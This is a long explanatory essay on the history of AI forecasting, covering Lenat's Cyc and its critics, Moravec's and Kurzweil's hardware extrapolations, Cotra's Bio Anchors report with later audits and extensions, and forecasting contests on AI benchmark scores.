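In 1995, a defender could fairly say that Cyc had not reached the critical size. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a system would need 20–50% of the million common concepts, and Cyc had about 100,000, or 10%. That defense is much weaker for a system with 30 million assertions, which is enough for a million concepts even at 30 assertions each. The 1985 article also suggested that if Cyc failed to improve the programs connected to it, perhaps it had not yet passed "the knee of the curve", an excuse that no result could rule out.

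So the main error was in the link from effort to result, the curve $r(K)$, which nobody had measured. Hand entry was tractable, though slower than promised, but the completeness premise failed. The list of stages left out inventing a new way to learn, because Lenat and Feigenbaum believed that researchers already had all the methods they needed and lacked only knowledge. Cyc's own development counts against that belief. It had two dozen specialized inference methods in 1989 and eventually over a thousand, and the most general one was so slow that, according to Liu, the team found the system ran faster with it turned off.

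### The critics of 1991

In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published an expanded version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper alongside a long review by Brian Cantwell Smith, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. Smith objected that they went straight from broad intuitions about intelligence to a detailed building plan, with no theory in between of what it is to represent something or to know it. He thought they had taken for granted the answers to several open questions, and were probably wrong about most of them: whether all knowledge has to be written out explicitly, whether the meaning of a statement depends on who uses it and where, and whether a system can understand a world in which it takes no part.

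Lenat and Feigenbaum published a reply, but they had already given their general answer to such objections in the 1987 paper, where they called it the *Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis*. They argued that people understand intelligence so poorly that the best way to study it is to build large programs that can surprise their makers and prove them wrong. This is a reasonable answer, and it commits them to accepting the results of building such a program.

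The project moved closer to Smith's view on one point, that the truth of a statement can depend on its context. For example, "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery or in total darkness. By 1995 Cyc stored every assertion in one or more explicit contexts, each with its own assumptions. This made Cyc more accurate, but someone still had to spell out the contexts.

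In *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, Yuret (1996) called Cyc's goal respectable but its method inadequate, and blamed three principles: that all knowledge must be explicit, that it must fit a single uniform framework, and that deduction must be the main way to draw conclusions. The objection to explicitness has held up best, because the systems that did acquire broad common sense store it in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can find a particular fact by reading them.

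In *Intelligence without Representation*, published in the same volume of the journal, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the practice of dividing intelligence into parts. AI researchers had split the problem into knowledge representation, planning, vision, language and so on, and each group assumed that the others would supply what it lacked. Brooks thought that nobody understood human intelligence well enough to choose the right pieces, and that even with the right pieces nobody would know how to connect them. These objections directly challenge the completeness and combination premises. He compared AI researchers to engineers of the 1890s who take a short ride in a modern airliner and go home to copy the seats and windows.

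Brooks also argued that the usual division hid the hard part. A researcher tells the program that a chair is something a person can sit on, and the program reasons from that description. But the researcher has already done the work that takes most of the intelligence, which is picking out chairs in a cluttered room and deciding which of their features matter. Brooks proposed building simple but complete creatures instead. A robot's lowest layer of control would avoid obstacles, the next would make the robot wander, and another would steer it toward distant places. Each layer would connect sensors to motors and would have to work before anyone added the next.

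Brooks based this choice on evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move and perceive well, and only a brief time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can act in the world. His doubts about the standard list of parts look good in hindsight, because the language models of the 2020s did not come from joining a planner to a parser and a knowledge base. His own order of work has held up much less well, since those models became fluent in language and strong in mathematics without first learning to move around in the physical world.

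### Common sense from text

Lenat had considered learning from text and rejected it. In 1985 he and his colleagues wrote that an encyclopedia in electronic form would be of little use, since the AI of the time could draw practically nothing from it. That was true. Lenat later made a stronger claim, using this pair of sentences:

- The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence.
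- The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence.

"They" means the police in one sentence and the demonstrators in the other. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such cases, but that they are trivial for anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators.

Hector Levesque later proposed a test made of sentence pairs like these, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, reports that by 2019 several language models had scored above 90% on it after extra training on similar problems. The paper doubts that the scores proved real common sense, and a model can get some pairs right from word associations alone. There is less reason for that doubt with later models, because they can also explain the answer and handle new variations.

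Text worked as a source of common sense because writers constantly rely on it, even though, as Lenat had pointed out, they almost never state it. A story in which a kettle whistles and somebody then pours tea makes sense only if the water is hot. A network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous number of such stories has to pick up the pattern, without anyone stating the rule. These networks start from random numbers, with no hand-built store of knowledge, so Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong to think that a machine needed one to reach the reading stage.

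### The case for Cyc

Cyc still has serious defenders, including Kenneth Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University. He has argued that it gets too little respect, because it was the first project to show that symbolic representation and reasoning could scale up to a large part of common sense. That description is fair, since Cyc showed that dozens of people could write millions of assertions about everyday life without the result collapsing into contradictions, which nobody knew was possible before 1984.

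The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, wrote a paper with Lenat in 2023, the year Lenat died. They argued that language models can't be fully trusted because they produce plausible text without a reliable chain of reasoning. Cyc, they said, can show each step from its assertions to its answer. They wanted to combine the two, for instance by having Cyc check what a language model writes.

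Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, make a similar case on behalf of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, with Forbus among the authors. They want a new public store of verified knowledge, and think Cyc's restrictive licensing kept a community from forming around it. They grant that language models do very well on tasks that require world knowledge, but object that this knowledge is implicit, so nobody can guarantee when a model will use it. For calculating income tax or planning a robot's actions safely, they would prefer rules that a person can inspect.

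Chaudhri and colleagues also say that researchers have not conclusively settled how far a system can get without a store of everyday common sense like Cyc's, a question Lenat asked in 1995. But they credit neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs (large databases of facts about particular people, places and things) with much of the progress on translation, speech understanding, spelling correction and information retrieval, which they list among the uses Lenat had in mind for Cyc. For those uses, at least, systems have got quite far without such a store. The defenders' best argument today is about checking a machine's conclusions, a much narrower job than the one Lenat gave Cyc in 1984.

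## Forecasts from computing power: Moravec, Kurzweil and biological anchors

While Douglas Lenat was estimating how many facts a mind needs, the roboticist Hans Moravec was estimating how many operations per second it performs. He then extrapolated the hardware trend to predict when an affordable computer would match that speed. Ray Kurzweil made the method famous in the 1990s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra developed it into the most detailed AI forecast of its day, but she underestimated how fast her main inputs would grow.

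### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists knew what it does and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. His vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

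$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to $10^{14}$, or 100 trillion.

Moravec based the retina figure on real programs. To extend it to the whole brain, he assumed that every cubic centimeter of brain computes as much as a cubic centimeter of retina, which nobody had shown. He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10 trillion.

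Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that its opponent, Kasparov, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction. An estimate 100 times higher would have implied a fraction of one three-thousandth, which would have sounded plausible too.

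Moravec reported in *Rise of the Robots* that high-end desktop computers had reached a billion instructions per second by the end of the 1990s. To match the brain's power, they had to become 100,000 times faster, which takes about 17 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, desktop computers would match the brain in about 2032, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

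### How Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates fared

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed over thirty years.

| Made in | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo program | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
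| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates depended on huge projects that never happened, so they can't count as failures. The table also shows how much the date depends on who is paying. In 1998 Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 100 trillion operations per second within a decade, and they did. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on when the price would fall to $1,000, which added about twenty years. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on training a single AI model, because they can then run millions of copies of it. Moravec pointed out this advantage of machines over animals in the same paper.

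The hardware arrived on schedule. In the early 2020s, graphics cards costing around $1,000 passed 100 trillion operations per second at the low precision that neural networks use, but no available program made such a card as intelligent as a person.

Moravec therefore also had to assume that software would keep up with hardware. He had some evidence for this, since programs that read print, recognized speech or followed roads had all improved as researchers got faster computers. His adviser John McCarthy still thought, much as he had in the Dartmouth proposal, that the field was mainly short of ideas. Moravec recalled him putting the shortage at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec was closer to the truth, but he calculated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. A machine with Moravec's $10^{14}$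 operations per second would need $10^9$ seconds for that, or about 32 years.

Moravec foresaw that manufacturers would train programs on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, and copy the results. A computer of that size could train GPT-3 in 12 days. But he never accounted for training when he set his dates. He forecast that robots would start to rival human intelligence in 2050, so that forecast is still unresolved.

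Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, extended the same trends in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted around 2000 that general AI would arrive in the late 2020s. That date has not passed, and the prediction looks far less eccentric now than it did then.

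The book also contains many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements and gave to nine volunteers to judge. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 judgments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the rest could not be classified. Armstrong and colleagues considered the combined 42% for "true" and "weakly true" impressive, because the predictions were often specific. Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, which suggests that he learned little from his misses.

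Kurzweil explained his trends with a "law of accelerating returns" that covers biological evolution as well as technology. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by imagining small changes to history. One more meteor impact could have delayed evolution by millions of years, so no law can determine its timing. But they found few plausible histories in which a technological civilization survived the last fifty years without exponential growth in computing, the only one of these trends that matters for forecasting AI.

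### Cotra's anchors

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Her 2020 draft report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimated when somebody could afford the computation to *train* a transformative model, which filled the gap in Moravec's method. She called a model transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her definition was based on a model's effects instead of its abilities, but her calculation still used the human brain as a reference point.

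The calculation, which the research group Epoch AI explains in detail, estimates how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and when a project could afford that much. For the first estimate, Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain and considered six answers, known as the biological anchors.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median operations | Weight |
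|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with quick feedback | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with slower feedback | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
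| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with very slow feedback | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were much too low.

The lifetime anchor shows how much judgment each figure involved. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes how Cotra allowed for machines being ten times less efficient than nature, which brought the requirement for a human-level machine to $10^{16}$ operations per second. That implies $10^{15}$ for the brain, ten times Moravec's figure. Thirty-two years is about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations while growing up. Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human-built devices usually perform worse than natural ones. It was also partly because,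 if the requirement were low, models of the size already trained by 2020 would probably have been transformative, and they weren't.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed about $10^{21}$ animals alive at any one time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

The three neural network anchors carried 65% of the weight. They differ in *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience a system needs before it is clear whether a change to it was an improvement. Feedback is immediate when a program predicts the next word, but may take months when someone is learning to run a company. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium ones to about 12 days, and the long ones to about 32 years. Training computation grows in proportion to the horizon because each round of feedback takes that much longer. She called the horizon length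 the largest source of uncertainty in the report because no existing data could settle it.

### From a requirement to a date

The second half of the calculation combines three trends:

- *Algorithms.* Better methods halve the computation needed to train a given model every two to three years or so, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- *Prices.* The cost of a given amount of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
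- *Spending.* The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The sum then doubles every two years until it approaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

The product of the three is the growth in effective compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. With a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms, Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give

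$$2^{\,1/2.5 \,+\, 1/2.5 \,+\, 1/2} \approx 2.5$$

times as much each year. She expected faster growth before 2025, as companies caught up with what large models were worth.

Together, the two halves gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI puts the exact median at 2052, while Tom Davidson, who later extended the model, puts it at 2053. Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid false precision. Her own published best guesses were 18% by 2036 and about 80% by 2100, and she thought someone could reasonably defend a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2090.

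This resembles a decompositional argument but is more cautious. The parts are numerical inputs, and the completeness premise is that training a transformative model takes only enough computation and ordinary progress in algorithms. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, conceded on his blog Cold Takes that the method treats computing power as the only major obstacle and that it probably isn't. Researchers also have to run experiments and find a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at each task. These further obstacles would make Cotra's date too early, but the errors found in her inputs so far would make it too late.

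### The audit

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander reviewed the inputs using a 2025 comparison by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. He found that Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices well, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centers. Two years later, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected far less spending than she did. She made a small error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a larger one by putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%. Dividing algorithmic progress out of the growth in effective computation leaves physical computation growing 2.8-fold a year in her forecast and 3.6-fold in reality. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account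 for about three quarters of her underestimate of total growth.

A simplified example shows how this affects the date. Training GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations, and the middle of Cotra's range was close to $10^{35}$, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the gap closes after $12/\log_{10} g$ years.

| Growth per year | Years | Counting from 2020 |
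|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Cotra's assumptions for after 2025) | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 (expected growth in the audit) | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 8.3 (the same with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7 (actual growth in the audit) | 11.7 | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for most of the change, as Alexander says. The last row assumes that the pace continues, which may not be possible. It implies about three million times GPT-3's physical computation by 2031, roughly the scale at which Crox expected electricity supply to become a limit.

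The reason for the error is clear, because Cotra wrote that of the four main components she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a model nobody has built, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

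Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error in this input, and the rest was already in the study. Alexander reports later research showing that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, while the most advanced language models still had plenty of room for improvement.

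The audit covers only the inputs, because it is too early to judge the conclusion. As of late 2026, AI has not had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so a date around 2050 could still be right. Alexander calls that date implausible because most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

### Davidson's extension and Crox's recalculation

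Cotra's model left out AI's contribution to AI research. Davidson added it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" meant that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

Davidson's best guess was that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, crossing that gap takes eight years. When he modeled the limits on human investment more carefully, this rose to about 12 years. He then let AI take over a growing share of the work on chips, algorithms and the wider economy, so that each advance speeds up the next, and the time fell to about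 five years. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years.

Using Cotra's distribution of training requirements, Davidson got a median of 2043 for general AI instead of 2053. Part of the ten-year difference came from the feedback, and part from allowing higher spending and more use of computing power to run AI systems after training. He still assumed that existing methods would be enough, and he left out both data and delays in deploying AI.

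In 2025 Crox made two changes to Davidson's model and got general AI in about 2030. Putting in Epoch AI's growth figures alone moved the model's standard forecast from 2040 to late 2034. He then lowered the training requirement from $10^{36}$ operations to $2 \times 10^{32}$, because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Alexander presents the 2030 forecast as the result of the first change, but it depends on both.

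### Was only one number wrong?

Alexander concludes that the structure of Bio Anchors was sound but one bad input made its forecast wrong. Progress has come mainly from increases in effective compute, as Cotra assumed, and has been fairly smooth. The strange anchors at the two ends of her range roughly cancel out, so using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

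Crox's second change complicates this account. In the simplified example, correcting algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 8.5 years. Lowering the requirement by a factor of about 50,000 brings it forward by the same amount, and a change of that size is well within the anchors' range of 13 orders of magnitude. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing the numbers he disagreed with, chiefly the requirement, and getting a median of about 2030. Since the two corrections lead to the same year, agreement on the year isn't evidence for one over the other.

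The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He did not believe that the computation in brains or in evolution sets the requirement for an engineered mind, which may work differently. He also expected that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find new ones well before then. Cotra had allowed for other routes, arguing that by the time hers was affordable, somebody would probably have succeeded by it or a cheaper one. But this reasoning makes her date more like a latest likely date than a median, which supports Yudkowsky's view that her forecast was too late.

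Alexander answers that no new paradigm has replaced the old one, though he grants that Yudkowsky was right about the direction. The reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which do better by computing for longer on each question, come closest to being an exception. Alexander thinks this change is too small to matter across 12 orders of magnitude. Others think it explains much of the recent speed-up, since GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's training computation, a smaller jump than between earlier generations.

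Readers replying to Alexander also objected that combining rough guesses works only when every guess is roughly right. If someone multiplies five quantities and each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about five. But if one guess could be wrong by a factor of a trillion, so could the product. Averaging several anchors helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not if the anchors are unrelated to that quantity. On this view, there is no reason to trust a middle figure that comes from two absurd extremes happening to cancel.

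There is a little evidence that biological anchors are relevant to predicting when general AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy compared natural and artificial devices in several fields to see how far human engineering lags behind evolution. One researcher who defended the method in the replies to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) said it "kinda sorta works" in cases where the answer is known. He called the support small and fragile, and wanted more comparisons, repeated for different dates. He still rated the method above every other way of predicting when general AI would arrive.

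The anchors are becoming testable. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, and at the same rate will reach the short-horizon anchor in late 2028. Each anchor they pass without producing transformative AI makes the lower estimates of the compute required less likely to be correct.

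### Fixed inputs and overconfidence

Two early critics came close to finding the weak input. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that hardware would keep getting cheaper, because with enough exponential growth computers eventually meet any requirement, even simulating evolution. Alexander finds this unconvincing, since the model is still useful for estimating when that happens. But nostalgebraist also warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms came from a single paper on image recognition.

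With two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organization Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty, because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for the halving times of prices and algorithms.

The simplified example supports him. With growth fixed at 3.6-fold a year, moving the requirement from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one shifts the date from 2036 to 2045. With the requirement fixed at $10^{35}$, raising growth from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year shifts it from 2050 to 2031. Cotra put most of her effort into the uncertainty about the requirement and treated the growth rate as nearly certain, but the growth rate could move the date twice as far. She published a spreadsheet in which anyone could change the inputs, and Kokotajlo's result shows that this was useful. But her headline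 distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

### Did the answer come first?

Some critics doubt that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed the published date. One commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten article suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion beforehand. The commenter thought that if one input had come out higher, Cotra might have adjusted another until the answer sounded reasonable, without intending to deceive anyone. The commenter noted that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed it mainly to further thought and conversation rather than events.

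Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust this input, because only one suitable study existed, and that even rounding its result up would have left the forecast far too late. In the simplified example, using the study's rate without slowing it moves the date from 2050 to about 2044. The commenter answered that the 2022 update had changed about five other things, so the model as a whole left plenty of room for adjustment. Both are right about different inputs, but neither point shows what Cotra would have done.

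In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky charged more broadly that Open Philanthropy had promoted badly founded beliefs, including a median of about thirty years, and had let them control its funding at the expense of saner ones. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model replied that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. Davidson's earlier date might otherwise seem to support the charge, because it appeared two months after ChatGPT had made such dates respectable. The researcher who defended the method added that before 2020, when nearly everyone else ignored the possibility, Open Philanthropy saw a real chance of general AI within two decades and spent money on that basis.

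## Forecasting one benchmark at a time

Cotra forecast computing power and then had to estimate how much ability it would produce. Forecasters who start from benchmarks avoid that step, because a score already measures an ability, if a narrow one. They extend the trend in the best scores so far to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level. A forecast for one test becomes part of a decompositional argument about general AI only when someone adds the claim that a system able to pass a certain set of tests would be generally intelligent. That claim is much harder to check than whether a system reached a score by the forecast date.

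### How to extend a benchmark trend

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of problems solved, so they can't go above 100%. They usually follow an S-curve because a typical test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As a system steadily improves, its score rises slowly at first, quickly as it solves the medium problems, and slowly again once only the hardest are left.

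The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve,

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

where $s$ is the score at time $t$, $t_0$ is the date at which it reaches 50%, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. The curve is easier to use with odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed. A score of 80% means odds of 4. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = e^{k(t-t_0)}.$$

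There is a good record of scores on MATH, a test made up of math contest problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, recorded the first three scores below in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The last comes from Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

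| Date | Best score on MATH | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 6.9% | 0.07 |
| June 2022 | 50.3% | 1.0 |
| June 2023 | 69.6% | 2.3 |
| January 2025 | 94.8% | 18 |

Over the whole period the odds grew about fivefold a year. Starting from 2%, growth at exactly that rate would give yearly scores of 9%, 34%, 72%, 93% and 98%. The score would rise 7 points in the first year and 38 in the third, even though the odds grow at a constant rate. A forecaster who saw the score go from 2% to 9% and drew a straight line would predict about 17% for the next year, half the 34% in this example. A straight line through 34% and 72% would predict an impossible score of 110%.

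Real scores are less regular. Suppose that in June 2023 a forecaster wanted to predict the score for January 2025 from the two most recent results. A straight line adds 19.3 points a year and gives 98.6%. The odds had grown 2.26-fold in the past year, so an S-curve gives

$$2.29 \times 2.26^{1.5} \approx 7.8,$$

or a score of 88.6%. The actual result was 94.8%, so the straight line came closer, though within weeks it would have passed 100%. The S-curve had a sensible shape but the wrong speed, because the odds then grew about fourfold a year. With the results from August 2021 and June 2022 instead, an S-curve predicts 95% for June 2023, far above the 69.6% that AI reached. Two scores are too few to fix the rate, and a single unusual model can distort it.

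The curve's lower and upper limits also need adjusting. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect system below 100%.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt's scores come from a contest that his research group started in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best result on each of four tests as of June in every year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each test. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their central guesses.

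| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress they expected on MATH, a score above 50% by 2025, but AI reached that score three years early.

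Timing made the error in the MATH forecast look worse. The forecast of 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier, but on the day it came due, Minerva, a Google model, raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%.

But the forecasters had also given such a jump almost no probability. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may excuse some of their overconfidence. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, which had no such limit. Yet 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for the MATH score in 2026.

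One of Steinhardt's readers suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores on earlier tests rose after release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH by mid-2021, so its low starting score was a poor guide to how hard it was.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year. The June 2023 result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. The MMLU result, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives as 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that just combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

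His forecast for MATH was a small decomposition. He listed possible improvements, estimated how many points each might add, and compared the total with the overall trend. Most of the improvements happened and had roughly the effects he expected. His list left out the extra data that larger models train on, which made his estimate too low. He also forgot that the next record holder might lack some advantage of the last one, Minerva. It had much less specialized math training, which made his estimate too high. The two errors offset each other, so the forecast was still good.

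Later accounts have made the contest sound more one-sided than it was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Steinhardt's 41st percentile in describing how forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt's experiment found the forecasts of both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) to be systematically too low. For the first year, however, the only evidence about experts was Steinhardt's own expectations and some informal conversations, and once experts made formal forecasts, they did better than the generalists.

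### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and included several questions on AI benchmarks. The organizers scored the first results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

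| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at 1 in 32,000. If they all depended on the same progress, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43. The second case is closer to the truth, because better language models improved all four results. The forecasts in the table therefore reflect one large mistake about how fast language models would improve, rather than four separate ones.

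Some of that mistake came from outdated information. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55% in the first round, before many of them had taken Minerva into account. They later raised it but remained below the experts.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. That result doesn't show that extending trends works well for AI, because many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that barely change.

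Forecasters have not always underestimated the speed of AI progress. A 2021 review cited by Open Philanthropy examined 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

### The forecasts for 2025

At least one group of forecasters did much better over the following years. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its readers to predict the year's best scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, and 421 people answered. Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast had been too slow, came third. Epoch AI analyzed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

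| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

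OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, had already raised two of the starting scores, to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The survey's organizers added those figures a few weeks late.

Percentage points give a misleading idea of which forecasts were best, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. The forecast for OSWorld was 13 points too low and the one for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, but in odds each was off by a factor of about 1.8. The forecast for Cybench was off by a factor of 2.8.

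Of the few respondents who explained their answers, some ignored the trend on Cybench and said only that the test was hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since those might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks. This second group was forecasting what companies would publish more than what their models could do, which is reasonable because a record exists only if somebody runs the test and reports the result. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have beaten it.

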